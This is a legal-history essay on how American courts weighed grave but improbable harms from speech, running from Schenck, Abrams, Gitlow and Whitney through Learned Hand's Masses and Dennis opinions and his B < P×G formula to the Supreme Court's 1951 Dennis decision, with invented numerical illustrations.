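# Weighing grave but unlikely harms in American free speech law: from Dennis to Brandenburg, and to AI

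## How American courts judged dangerous speech before 1950

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution, in force since 1791, bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press." Courts have never taken it to protect all speech. Much of free speech law consists of rules for deciding when the harm that speech may cause is serious, likely and immediate enough for the government to step in. American judges worked out early versions of these rules in prosecutions of pacifists, socialists and anarchists. The rules are hardest to apply when speech is very unlikely to cause harm but the possible harm is enormous. Judges had to decide whether a government may restrict such speech in cases about revolutionary leaflets in 1919 and the Communist Party in 1950, and laws meant to prevent catastrophes from artificial intelligence raise the question again.

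One way to compare such risks is by expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by the probability that it happens:

- A 50% chance of a riot that kills 2 people: 0.5 × 2 = 1 expected death.
- A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills 10 million: 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths.

By this measure the disaster is ten times worse than the riot, although it will almost certainly never occur. A government that considered only expected harm would act first against the speech that risks the disaster. Expected harm also doesn't depend on timing, so a death twenty years away counts as much as a death tonight. The judges in the early cases did not calculate expected harm, but they all had to assess probability, seriousness and nearness, and they disagreed most about nearness.

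In all of the cases, a court has to decide whether the First Amendment applies to an activity before it weighs any harm. Lawyers call this question coverage. A price-fixing agreement consists of words, but an antitrust prosecution raises no serious free speech question. The Amendment clearly covers a revolutionary pamphlet, but the pamphlet's author may still go to prison if the government's reasons are good enough.

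The other idea is the distinction between prior restraint, a court order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, and subsequent punishment, which falls on the speaker afterwards. According to Justia's *Subsequent Punishment*, a commentary on the case law, the controversy at the time of ratification was almost exclusively about prior restraint, while modern disputes have largely been about punishment. Most of the cases below are criminal prosecutions.

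### Bad tendency, and a new phrase for it

Early in the twentieth century, most American courts used what is now called the bad tendency test, which had roots in English common law. The government could punish words that tended to cause something it had the power to forbid. No one had to estimate how likely the result was or when it might happen. Almost any probability above zero was enough, even if the tendency was remote.

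*Schenck v. United States* (1919) arose from a leaflet that two Socialist leaders, Charles Schenck and Elizabeth Baer, sent to men drafted for the First World War. The leaflet compared conscription to slavery and urged readers to assert their rights, though in form it recommended only peaceful measures such as a petition for repeal. A jury convicted Schenck and Baer under the Espionage Act of 1917 of conspiring to obstruct recruitment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent, which he called a matter of "proximity and degree" (opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Early “Subversive Advocacy” Cases and the Evolution of the Brandenburg Test*).

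Read literally, "clear and present danger" requires the danger to be probable (clear) and near in time (present), but the harm need only be one that Congress may lawfully prevent. Holmes then upheld the convictions in *Schenck* without asking whether the leaflet was likely to change any draftee's conduct. He saw no reason to make success a condition of guilt if the act, its tendency and the intent behind it were the same either way. He also relied heavily on the war, reasoning that a nation at war need not tolerate everything it would tolerate in peacetime.

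Two more cases a week later confirm that the phrase had little effect at first. Jacob Frohwerk had received ten years in prison for articles in a German-language newspaper in Missouri. Holmes conceded that there had been no special effort to reach men subject to the draft, but affirmed because the paper might have circulated "where a little breath would be enough to kindle a flame." Eugene Debs, the Socialist leader, also got ten years, for a speech in Canton, Ohio. Holmes approved a jury instruction based on the "natural tendency and reasonably probable effect" of the words, together with specific intent. That test is somewhat stricter than bare tendency because it includes probability and intent, but it does not include how soon the harm would come.

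### Abrams: the danger becomes immediate

By November 1919 Holmes had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. Jacob Abrams and his co-defendants, all born in Russia, had printed 5,000 leaflets in English and Yiddish against American intervention in the Russian Revolution and thrown some from a window in New York. One leaflet called for a general strike and told munitions workers that their bullets would kill Russians as well as Germans. The trial court imposed twenty-year sentences.

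Justice John Clarke wrote the majority opinion upholding the convictions in *Abrams et al. v. United States* (1919). He held that people must answer for the effects that their acts are likely to produce, and then described the effect of the leaflet "if it should become effective, as they hoped it might." Because he measured the harm on the assumption that the appeal succeeded, he never had to ask whether a leaflet thrown from a window would lead anyone to stop work.

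Holmes, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis, wrote in his dissent from Clarke's opinion that nobody could suppose that "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" presented an immediate danger to the war effort. He argued that Congress could limit the expression of opinion only where there was a present danger of immediate evil, or an intent to bring one about. The seriousness of the harm was not enough by itself. Holmes would have protected even opinions "fraught with death" unless they threatened such immediate interference with the law's purposes that only an immediate check could save the country.

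In this version, intent can still take the place of danger, so people could go to prison for harmless speech. Holmes took the idea from the law of criminal attempts, under which someone who tries and fails can still be guilty. He thought that publishing the strike leaflet for the very purpose of obstructing the war might qualify, and he dissented partly because he found no such purpose. At the end, he limited his argument to "expressions of opinion and exhortations."

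### Gitlow: the spark and the jeweler's scale

The First Amendment names only Congress, and the National Constitution Center's *Gitlow v. New York* notes that it at first bound only the national government. In *Gitlow v. People of New York* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the first time that the Fourteenth Amendment protects free speech against the states too, but it ruled for the state. Benjamin Gitlow was the business manager of a radical paper that had printed 16,000 copies of a "Left Wing Manifesto" calling for mass strikes to destroy the parliamentary state. New York had made it a felony to advocate the violent overthrow of government. The prosecution offered no evidence that the Manifesto had any effect, and the Manifesto itself said that the final struggle might last for "years and tens of years."

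Justice Edward Sanford's majority opinion in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) is the fullest defence of the bad tendency test. Part of it concerns who decides whether speech is dangerous. When a law forbids conduct in general terms and prosecutors apply it to words, a court should consider the likely effect of those words. Sanford confined *Schenck* to such cases. When the legislature has already judged a whole class of utterances dangerous, courts must give that judgment great weight, and whether a particular pamphlet was likely to do harm "is not open to consideration."

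Sanford also argued that a state may suppress a threat "in its incipiency," without weighing the danger from each utterance on a jeweler's scale, because a single revolutionary spark may smoulder and then burst into a great fire. Borrowing from an Illinois court, he added that if a state had to wait until the danger was certain, its right to protect itself would arise only at the moment of its overthrow, when no prosecutors or courts would be left to enforce the law.

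Sanford's argument about irreversible harm is serious, and versions of it recur whenever people fear an event from which a society could not recover. But it refutes only a rule requiring certainty, which nobody in the case proposed. Holmes's test was present danger, and he saw no such danger of an attempted uprising by the "admittedly small minority" who shared Gitlow's views. To the charge that the Manifesto was an incitement, he replied that every idea is one, since ideas are offered for belief and people act on what they believe. Without some requirement that the harm be likely and near, Sanford's reasoning would apply to any doctrine whose worst outcome is bad enough. Holmes did allow that an attempt to start an uprising at once would have been a different matter, though he left open whether it would have been too futile to count.

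### Brandeis and the time to answer

Holmes did not really explain in either dissent why the nearness of a harm should matter so much, given that a grave harm ten years off is still grave. Brandeis explained this in *Whitney v. California* (1927).

Anita Whitney helped organize the California branch of the Communist Labor Party. She testified that she did not want it to be an instrument of violence, but California had made it a crime to organize or knowingly join a group that advocated political change by unlawful force. The Court upheld her conviction, again deferring to the legislature. Sanford added that joint action threatens the public peace more than isolated speech does.

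Brandeis, joined by Holmes, agreed with the result on narrow grounds. Whitney had never asked the trial court to decide whether there was a clear and present danger, and there was some evidence of a conspiracy to commit serious crimes at the time. He disagreed with the majority on everything else. In his opinion, most of which accompanies the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Whitney v. California Case*, he begins by admitting that the Court had never settled when a danger is clear, how remote it may be and still count as present, or how serious the evil must be.

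Brandeis made each element necessary. There must be reasonable ground to fear that serious evil will result, and reasonable ground to believe that it is imminent. To illustrate seriousness, he described a society that teaches people they have a moral right to walk across unfenced waste land. The state could not make it a felony to join, even if the society's advocacy were about to lead to a trespass, because the harm is too small. Some violence or damage to property would not be enough either; there had to be a probability of serious injury to the state. He also observed that every denunciation of a law makes it a little more likely that someone will break it, and that approving of lawbreaking or teaching it raises the chance further. None of these increases justified suppression on its own, although under an expected-harm rule each of them would if the feared harm were large enough.

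Brandeis required imminence for a practical reason. He thought discussion ordinarily gives adequate protection against bad arguments, because people can answer them. If there is time to expose the falsehood before the harm arrives, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence." Only an emergency, in which the evil may come before there is a chance for full discussion, justifies suppressing speech. The American Institute in Taiwan introduction notes that some have called this a "time to answer" test, which describes Brandeis's reasoning better than "clear and present danger." He wrote that fear of serious injury could not justify suppression on its own, because "men feared witches and burned women."

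He also argued that a legislature's declaration of danger created only a presumption, which a defendant could rebut by showing that no emergency existed.

Brandeis's argument depends on the danger arising through listeners' opinions, which other people can change. He had no occasion to consider a text that gives a method to someone who already intends harm. A good counterargument does very little in that case, however much time there is. This limit is consistent with Holmes's remark that he was speaking only of opinions and exhortations, and with his observation in *Frohwerk* that nobody had ever thought the Constitution protected the counselling of a murder.

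### The dissent becomes the rule

Over the next two decades, as Justia recounts, the Court moved toward Holmes and Brandeis without overruling *Gitlow* or *Whitney*. In *Herndon v. Lowry* (1937) it narrowly refused to let a state convict people for the "dangerous tendency" of their words. In *Thornhill v. Alabama* (1940) it struck down a ban on picketing because picketing carried no inherent clear and present danger of violence or disorder. The Court used its strictest wording in cases about newspapers and others who criticized judges. *Bridges v. California* (1941) required an "extremely serious" evil and an "extremely high" degree of imminence, and *Craig v. Harney* (1947) held that the danger "must not be remote or even probable; it must immediately imperil." Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in *Bridges*, accepted the phrase "clear and present danger" but took it to mean a reasonable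 tendency, so a judge could use the phrase without applying a strict test.

In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), a case about adulterated milk, the Court indicated that it would defer to legislatures on economic regulation but look harder at laws touching the Bill of Rights, as Pressbooks' *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action* explains. Later courts turned this into levels of review. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content, the government must show a compelling interest and a law that restricts no more speech than necessary. Under intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that burden speech for other reasons, such as a limit on loudspeaker noise, the government must show an important interest and a law that fits it reasonably closely. Neither level sets a minimum probability of harm.

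The cases from *Thornhill* to *Craig* involved modest harms, either disorder on a picket line or pressure on a judge. None tested whether courts would still require imminence when the government said it was preventing a revolution.

### Hand's other road

In 1917, two years before *Schenck*, the federal trial judge Learned Hand proposed judging speech without considering how likely it was to cause harm. The case before him began when the New York postmaster refused to carry an issue of *The Masses*, a socialist magazine, because he said it violated the Espionage Act. The publisher sued. The refusal was closer to a prior restraint than the later prosecutions were, since it kept the issue out of the mails instead of punishing it afterwards.

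In *Masses Pub. Co. v. Patten*, Hand (1917) judged speech by its words rather than its likely consequences. He accepted nearly all of the government's claims about those consequences, including that attacks on the war encouraged the enemy and that discontent at home made soldiers more likely to disobey. But he thought that if a tendency to cause disobedience were the test, every political agitation likely to create a seditious temper would be illegal. Under his test, speakers cross the line when they urge others to see breaking the law as their duty or interest. *The Masses* had printed a poem praising the jailed anarchists Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman, and had expressed admiration for men who refused the draft. Readers might want to imitate them, but nothing in the passages told anyone to. Hand ordered a preliminary injunction against the postmaster.

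Judge Learned Hand said that he was interpreting a statute and that Congress might have the power to go further in wartime, but the University of Baltimore's *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten* describes his opinion as in effect an exposition of First Amendment principles.

Hand's test and Holmes's have opposite weaknesses. Hand's fully protects a fiery critic of the war even when people are likely to act on what they read, and it does not depend on a frightened jury's guess about the future. Shapiro (1986), in *Masses Publishing Company v. Patten*, reports that some think it protects speech better than the danger rule for this kind of reason. But it does not protect a harmless crank who urges lawbreaking, because once the words themselves amount to counsel, it does not consider how likely, serious or near the harm is. Gitlow would probably have lost under Hand's test, since his Manifesto called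 for the destruction of the state by mass strikes that the courts considered unlawful. Under Holmes's he would have gone free because nobody was about to act.

An appeals judge stayed Hand's order in August 1917, and the federal appeals court in New York reversed it in November, according to FIRE's *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten*, a collection of court documents from a free speech advocacy group. Admirers kept the opinion from being forgotten, and the Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee dedicated his book *Freedom of Speech* (1920) to Hand. By 1950 Hand was chief judge of the court that had reversed him. When the leaders of the Communist Party appealed their convictions there, in *United States v. Dennis*, he had to work out what "clear and present danger" required when the feared harm was the overthrow of the government.

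## Learned Hand's formula in United States v. Dennis (1950)

In 1949 eleven leaders of the American Communist Party, including its general secretary, Eugene Dennis, stood trial in New York under the Smith Act of 1940. The Act made it a crime to advocate or teach the violent overthrow of any government in the United States, to help organize a group that did so, or to conspire to do either. Prosecutors charged the defendants with conspiracy. In *United States v. Dennis*, Hand (1950) described the charge as an agreement to organize the Party as a group that would teach and advocate overthrow by force, and to teach that overthrow was a duty and a necessity. Prosecutors did not accuse the defendants of attempting a revolution or of agreeing to start one on any particular day.

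At trial, the defendants first argued that the court's jury lists favored the rich, a challenge that began on January 20, 1949 and took 23 days. The government then spent 40 days presenting its case, and the defense spent 75. The jury convicted all eleven defendants on October 14, 1949, on an indictment covering April 1945 to July 1948. Hand affirmed the convictions on August 1, 1950, writing for himself and Judge Thomas Swan. Judge Harrie Chase agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning.

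The defendants said that the Party meant to win power lawfully and would use force only against opponents who tried to take it back. Hand agreed that the First Amendment would have protected that program, however revolutionary. But he thought the Party's own pamphlets flatly contradicted this account, because they taught that a capitalist class would never give up power just because it had lost a vote. The jury had found that the defendants taught violence and meant it, but the pamphlets set no date for the uprising. According to them, a chance would come some day, perhaps in a financial crisis, and the workers would then have to take power by force.

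### From a phrase to a comparison

Hand first considered a rule under which political persuasion loses its protection whenever the speaker couples it with a call to use unlawful means, whether the crime is near or remote. This is close to his own test in *Masses*, and he thought the defendants would have lost under it. But the Supreme Court had protected political speech more than that since the First World War, and he considered himself bound. According to the University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States*, a teaching note that relies on Hand's biographer Gerald Gunther, he apparently still preferred the *Masses* approach in private.

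The precedents did not settle how much more protection to give. Hand went through three decades of them in what he called a "wearisome analysis." In cases about leaflets and licences, the justices had repeated "clear and present danger" without defining how grave or how imminent the danger must be, or whether more of one could make up for less of the other. The cases about newspapers that attacked judges did not help him decide how far off a danger could be, since an attack on a judge affects a pending case almost at once or not at all. Hand admitted that the dissenters in *Gitlow* had required immediacy even for direct incitement to rebellion, but he pointed out that they had also emphasized how unlikely Gitlow was to succeed.

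Hand got the most help from *American Communications Association v. Douds*. In that case, decided earlier in 1950, the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied unions certain legal benefits unless their officers swore that they were not Communists. The feared harm was political strikes that would disrupt commerce. Hand took *Douds* to mean that "clear and present danger" has no fixed content and that a judge applying it must always compare interests. He conceded that political strikes were a closer danger than revolution, but he let the gravity of a revolution make up for its remoteness, because it would be "vastly graver if it be realized."

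The formula follows a few lines later. In each case, Hand wrote, courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," is enough to justify as much restriction of speech "as is necessary to avoid the danger." Later in the opinion he described the same test as a comparison between "the mischief of the repression" and the discounted evil. Write B for the cost to free speech, P for the probability of the harm and G for its gravity. The government may then restrict the speech when

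B < P × G

The right-hand side is the expected harm. Discounting by improbability means that a harm with a 10% chance of happening counts for a tenth of its full weight.

The words "necessary to avoid the danger" are easy to pass over, but they do a lot of work. B is the cost of the least restriction that would avoid the danger, which may be much smaller than the restriction the government has chosen. If a narrower law would do the job, the broader one fails, however large P × G is. A restriction also has to reduce the danger before anyone can call it necessary. If it lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, then the government gains only the difference:

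B < (P₀ − P₁) × G

This is the same as the first inequality only if the restriction removes the danger completely. If jailing a party's leaders lowers the chance of revolution from 2% to 1.9%, the government may count only that tenth of a percentage point in its favor, not the whole 2%.

Hand did not make this comparison in *Dennis*. Near the end of his opinion he said it was not for the court to decide whether the prosecution weakened the Communist movement or "only creates more disciples." Judges normally say this about a prosecutor's choices, but it is hard to reconcile with his formula, since a prosecution that creates more disciples avoids no danger.

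### The same arithmetic for a barge

Three years earlier Hand had used the same structure in a case about a sunken barge, and that version became far better known among lawyers. In January 1944 the crew of a tug, the *Carroll*, was moving barges in New York harbor. Soon after the crew adjusted the lines of the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, the lines gave way and she drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the attendant who should have been on board had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

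The barge's owner wanted the full value of the loss from the companies responsible for the tug. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. He said the owner's duty depended on the probability that a barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Hand held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

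In *Dennis* the restriction of speech takes the place of the attendant, and the overthrow of the government takes the place of the sinking. The formula is the same, but it is much harder to apply to speech because the circumstances differ. The *Anna C* had already sunk, and the only issue was who would pay. Barges also break loose often enough that people who work in a harbor roughly know the odds. The barge owner chose whether to have an attendant and would have paid for one, whereas in *Dennis* the government chose the precaution and the burden fell on other people. It would also be hard to prove the government wrong, because one would expect no revolution whether the prosecution had worked or had been pointless.

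Hand doubted that the formula could work as arithmetic. In the Second Circuit's *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), a case about a car accident, he wrote that the factors practically could not be quantified and that a decision always involved some "choice between incommensurables," or things with no common measure. The law therefore left the choice to a jury, whose view was most likely to match commonly accepted standards. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote the test as an equation and then called all such attempts "illusory." At best, he wrote, they directed attention to the factor that decided a case. He added that probability might in theory be estimated from statistics, but that statistics were never available.

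Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the negligence test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and did not use it to settle the question of negligence in any of them. Wright thinks even *Carroll Towing* was decided on the ground that the attendant had no excuse. Hand never mentioned the test in a negligence case after *Moisan*, which involved a skidding truck, but he relied on it eight months later in *Dennis*.

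### Why a distant harm should count as much as a near one

Hand said that he had purposely written "improbability" where earlier judges might have written "remoteness." A remote danger can be unlikely or far off in time. Holmes and Brandeis had counted both against the government, but Hand counted only improbability.

Hand thought it "wholly irrational" to prevent a harm due next month but put up with an equally grave and equally probable one due in twenty years. In his view, only "an indifference to those who come after us" could explain it. He was claiming that someone who will suffer in twenty years deserves as much protection as someone who will suffer tomorrow. If that is right, it rules out time discounting, the practice of counting a harm for less merely because it is further off.

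Hand gave two reasons why immediacy had seemed so important to careful judges. First, an interval between the speech and the harm leaves time for something to limit the effect of the speech or change its importance. Second, all prediction is guesswork and becomes less reliable the further ahead one looks. On this view, a judge should consider delay only when estimating the probability of the harm.

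The two reasons affect the calculation differently. Intervening events lower the probability and therefore the expected harm, but unreliability need not lower the expected harm. Suppose a judge thinks the chance of an uprising is 10% but admits that it could be anything from 0 to 20%, with every value equally likely. The average is still 10%, so P × G is unchanged. A judge might reasonably want firmer evidence before sending someone to prison on a twenty-year forecast, but that is a view about how much proof the government should need, and Hand's formula has no term for it.

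Hand attributed his account of immediacy to Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney*, which is only partly fair. In Brandeis's view, the government had to rely on discussion if there was time for it. Under Hand's formula, a judge predicts how much good discussion will do and may conclude that it will do very little. Brandeis's rule spared judges from making that prediction during a panic.

Delay also bears on the word "necessary," because a restriction isn't necessary today if the government can act just as effectively later, when it knows more. Hand's answer to this is probably the strongest passage in the opinion. The jury had found that the defendants would strike as soon as success seemed possible, and no sensible revolutionary would strike sooner. If the government has to wait for them to move, they will choose a time when the country is least able to resist because it is at war abroad, politically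 divided or in financial trouble. Unlike Sanford's argument in *Gitlow*, this one has force against a rule requiring imminence, which is what Holmes and Brandeis had actually proposed.

The strength of Hand's argument against waiting depends on what the government could do in the meantime. People who plan to seize a country have to collect weapons, recruit soldiers or plan attacks, and the police can arrest them for that. If they can usually be caught at that stage, waiting adds little danger. Hand didn't consider this. The only reason he saw for waiting was that discussion and publicity might weaken the Party. He granted that this might be enough in ordinary times and against a less formidable group, but he was certain it was not enough here.

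### A worked example

Suppose a restriction would do 50 units of harm to free speech and completely remove a danger. The units and all the numbers below are invented.

| Threat | Probability | Gravity | When | P × G | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 1,000 | Next year | 100 | Yes |
| Lower probability | 1% | 1,000 | Next year | 10 | No |
| Lower probability, greater gravity | 1% | 10,000 | Next year | 100 | Yes |
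| Tiny probability, enormous gravity | 1 in a million | 100 million | Next year | 100 | Yes |
| Starting case, much later | 10% | 1,000 | In 20 years | 100 | Yes |
| Much later, with time for things to change | 3% | 1,000 | In 20 years | 30 | No |

Cutting the probability of harm from 10% to 1% protects the speaker. If the government then fears a harm ten times as grave, the speaker loses that protection without having done anything different.

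The one-in-a-million case gets the same score as the starting case because the formula has no probability floor, a minimum likelihood that a harm must reach before a court counts it. Ronald Steiner writes in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia that even a small probability could justify suppression if the supposed harm is grave enough. Under the formula, a restriction is justified at any probability above zero if the gravity of the harm exceeds B ÷ P. With B at 50 and odds of one in a billion, any harm above 50 billion units is enough.

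Moving the harm in the starting case from next year to twenty years from now doesn't change the result if the probability stays the same. An economist who discounted future harms at 5% a year would shrink the 100 units to about 38 and let the speaker talk. Hand would have thought that indefensible. Under his formula, the result changes only if the delay makes the harm less likely, for instance because the movement may split or lose its audience before it can act. In the last row, this lowers the probability to 3%.

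The table assumes that only silencing the speaker would help. If the police in the starting case could instead stop nine plots in ten by arresting people once they start preparing violence, silencing the speaker would prevent only the tenth. The gain would be 1% × 1,000 = 10 units, and the harm to free speech would still be 50, so the speech would be protected. The threat is as grave and as likely as before, but arrests can provide most of the restriction's apparent benefit. A judge who looks only at probability and gravity will miss this.

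### The summer of 1948

Hand asked how imminent the conspiracy was when the grand jury issued the indictment in the summer of 1948, and he immediately restated "how imminent" as "how probable of execution." He did not put any numbers into his formula.

Hand did not want to punish isolated fanatics. He thought a society confident in its own stability might well be wiser to let a bitter outcast rave to whatever crowd he could find. He also admitted that the Smith Act, read literally, would make a criminal of a "half crazy zealot on a soap box" who called for an immediate march on Washington. Hand's formula would protect the zealot because his chance of success is negligible, but the *Masses* test would not.

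The Communist Party seemed to Hand entirely different. It had thousands of members under rigid discipline, many of them with what he called a religious faith in the cause, and it ran an extensive system of schools. But most of his evidence that the danger was probable came from outside the United States. The Soviet Union had been Communist for thirty years. Most of Western Europe had important Communist parties, and he said the defendants were acting in close concert with the wider movement. Soviet forces were blockading the western sectors of Berlin, and only the unexpected success of the airlift had kept Britain, France and the United States from being forced out. Any border skirmish or diplomatic incident, he wrote, might be "a spark in the tinder-box" and lead to war. He did not see how anyone could ask for a more probable danger, short of waiting until the eve of war.

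This is good evidence that war was a real possibility in 1948, but much weaker evidence of a Communist revolution in America. The harm in the indictment required a war or comparable crisis, an attempt by the Party, and some prospect that the attempt would succeed. If the chance of a crisis were 30%, the chance that the Party would then make an attempt 50%, and the chance that the attempt would seriously threaten the government 10%, the overall chance would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.5%. These figures are invented too, but with any realistic figures each step would make the final outcome less likely. The foreign events Hand cited mostly concerned the first step. For the second he had the jury's finding on intent, and for the third he relied on the observation that similar preparations had helped to bring down governments in other countries over the previous thirty years. He did not compare those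 governments with the American one, which was presumably much harder to overthrow.

The difficulty with Hand's formula is that even a 1.5% chance would probably be enough, given what was at stake. In weighing the danger, Hand mentioned no stock of weapons, plan of attack or attempt at violence by the Party in America, and the formula did not require him to.

The jury also had not found that the danger was probable. Hand said that the chance of speech bringing about an evil is a question of fact, but that weighing the evil against the repression is a question of law, because it means choosing between conflicting interests. Legislatures normally make such choices, but in his view Congress had left these to the courts because it could not write a rule for every occasion. He knew that juries make similar choices in negligence cases, but those usually concern only the parties to a private suit.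 If juries weighed free speech against national security, different juries would reach different answers and no higher court could correct them.

Probability was the only factor that Hand called a matter of fact, but the jury did not decide it. The trial judge had asked the jury only whether the defendants intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit." He decided the question of danger himself, and Hand approved. Hand then estimated the probability from general knowledge of world affairs, so the defendants had no witness to cross-examine about it.

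The same problem came up over evidence. The defendants wanted to introduce many Party publications that did not mention violence. Hand accepted that these could be relevant to one issue, whether so much peaceful agitation might obscure the violent passages and make an actual resort to violence "too improbable to count." But he held that the trial judge had admitted enough samples and that more would only have been wearisome. The phrase "too improbable to count" sounds like a probability floor, but Hand did not say where the floor would lie, and his formula as stated does not include one.

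Chase would have avoided these questions by following *Gitlow*. He agreed that judges should weigh the gravity and likelihood of an evil against the loss of speech. But he thought that urging people to overthrow the government by force had so little value that Congress could ban it outright once it reasonably found such advocacy dangerous. Hand had limited himself to the summer of 1948, but Chase found ample support for such a finding in the fighting in Korea, a Communist spy ring in Canada and the conviction of a British atomic scientist for espionage. Judges would have less to decide under his approach than under Hand's, and speakers would have even less protection, because no court would examine the danger that a particular group posed.

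### Can judges do without weighing?

The most basic objection to the formula is that its two sides have no common unit. Nobody can quantify the harm of overthrowing a government or of jailing a party's leaders, and Hand had made the same point about car accidents. Without units, a judge compares impressions and tends to favour the one he describes at greater length. Hand began his discussion of free speech with an eloquent account of its value, based on scepticism toward all political orthodoxy. But when he applied the formula, he described the Communist threat in detail and said almost nothing about the harm the convictions would do. He didn't ask, for example, how many people with lawful left-wing opinions would now keep quiet.

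A judge is also unlikely to find a burden on speech that outweighs the end of constitutional government. If the harm is bad enough, the outcome is settled before anyone considers the evidence about probability. In principle, the other side can use the same reasoning. There is some small probability that a government used to imprisoning opposition leaders will end up abolishing self-government, which is as grave a harm as the one Hand feared. The formula lets a judge add this risk to B. But then the judge is comparing two enormous harms, each multiplied by a tiny probability, and the answer depends almost entirely on which probability the judge takes more seriously. In the summer of 1948, few American judges would have worried more about the prosecutors than about the Communists.

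Hand's answer to all this was that judges cannot avoid the choice. He admitted that courts using his standard would sometimes tolerate incitement they should forbid and repress speech they should allow, but he thought that refusing to choose was as much a failure of duty as being indifferent to people's rights. Lancaster (1957), in *Judge Hand's Views on the Free Speech Problem*, admired him for this and regarded the balancing of social interests as the lesson of his whole career. Hand's defence doesn't depend on having numbers, either. *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, an article in the *Cornell Law Review*, treats the difficulty of measuring the costs and benefits of speech as a serious challenge, but argues that people can still balance them informally and intuitively, as they constantly do when deciding whether a risk is worth taking.

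This defence is correct but incomplete. A judge who always protects speech until the last moment has also weighed harms against benefits, but in advance and for every case. The defence doesn't show that judges should weigh them afresh in each case, during the emergency, when the government supplies most of the information. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that both courts and ordinary people overstate dangers that are very unlikely but emotionally vivid, and that requiring a minimum probability corrects for this. Hand's opinion is a fairly good example of the problem. He was among the most careful judges in the country and had written the *Masses* opinion during a war, yet he treated the risk of war over Berlin as if it were the risk of revolution at home.

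The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on October 23, 1950, and the following year Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula.

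## The Supreme Court's Dennis decision (1951) and the retreat from it

Eight justices heard the Communist leaders' appeal in December 1950. The ninth, Tom Clark, took no part because he had been Attorney General when the government brought the indictment. On June 4, 1951, the Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* by six votes to two. Vinson wrote for himself and Justices Stanley Reed, Harold Burton and Sherman Minton, so Hand's formula had four votes, one short of a majority of the eight. Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions for their own reasons, without using the formula. Hugo Black and William Douglas dissented.

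The justices had agreed to decide only whether the Smith Act violated the First Amendment or was unconstitutionally vague. They would not consider whether the evidence was strong enough, how officials had chosen the jury, or whether the trial had been fair. Black protested that this excluded two good reasons for reversal, one of which was that a juror had been violently hostile to the defendants. Because of this limit, Vinson took his account of the Party from Hand's opinion rather than from the 16,000-page trial record.

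### Four votes for the formula

Vinson accepted that the Court had been moving toward Holmes and Brandeis, and he didn't try to revive *Gitlow*. He agreed that a direct restriction on speech needed a clear and present danger. But he argued that Holmes and Brandeis had dissented in the leaflet cases because the defendants' efforts were puny, and that they had never faced a disciplined organization "in the context of world crisis after crisis." This is fair to Holmes, who had stressed how silly Abrams's leaflet was. But it leaves out Brandeis's point that speech should be answered rather than suppressed when there is time, and a party that expected to wait years before acting would leave its opponents time to answer it.

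Vinson wrote that the test did not require the government to wait "until the putsch is about to be executed." In his view, if leaders are training members to strike when the time seems right, the government has to act. He compared the situation to a chemical reaction in which the ingredients are present and only the catalyst is missing. He then adopted Hand's sentence word for word, calling it as "succinct and inclusive" as any the Court could devise.

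Just before that, however, Vinson had said that "success or probability of success" was not the criterion, because even a doomed uprising would do great physical and political damage. A test that discounts by improbability can ignore the chance of success only if the harm in question is the attempt itself. Vinson did conclude that the defendants had created a danger of "an attempt to overthrow the Government." But then the test must also use the gravity of an attempt, and he explained the weight of the government's interest in terms of overthrow itself, which would destroy the "ultimate value of any society."

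Mixing the two makes a large difference. In the last section's invented figures, the chance of an attempt was 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Suppose that one attempt in ten would succeed, and that a successful overthrow does 10,000 units of harm and a failed attempt 200.

- Each outcome at its own gravity: 0.15 × (0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 200) = 177 units.
- Every attempt at the gravity of overthrow: 0.15 × 10,000 = 1,500 units.

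The second figure is more than eight times too high. Vinson made no such calculation, and he may have thought a failed uprising grave enough by itself. But he didn't say how grave it would be, and a reader of his opinion could easily combine the probability of a failed uprising with the gravity of a successful revolution.

### Two votes to convict without it

Frankfurter agreed with the defendants that the Court's earlier opinions had encouraged people to believe that the government may restrict speech only when the danger is imminent. He thought the Court could not honestly get around those opinions by redefining "clear" and "present" to mean a probability worth taking seriously, as Hand had more or less done. Hand, as a lower-court judge, had to work with the Supreme Court's words, but Frankfurter thought the justices should admit that they had said too much.

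He preferred to weigh the interests openly. Since nobody can measure them, he reasoned, the question is who should weigh them, and in a democracy that is Congress. Judges should step in only if Congress had no reasonable basis for its choice. He deferred less completely than Sanford had. He thought it took "excessive tolerance of the legislative judgment" to believe that Gitlow's manifesto justified serious concern, and he said the Smith Act could not reach a case like Gitlow's.

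Frankfurter also described the harm the convictions would do to speech, which Hand had barely attempted. He wrote that punishing people who advocate overthrow would also silence critics who feared being mistaken for revolutionaries, and he called it "self-delusion" to think otherwise. But he left it to Congress to decide whether that harm was justified.

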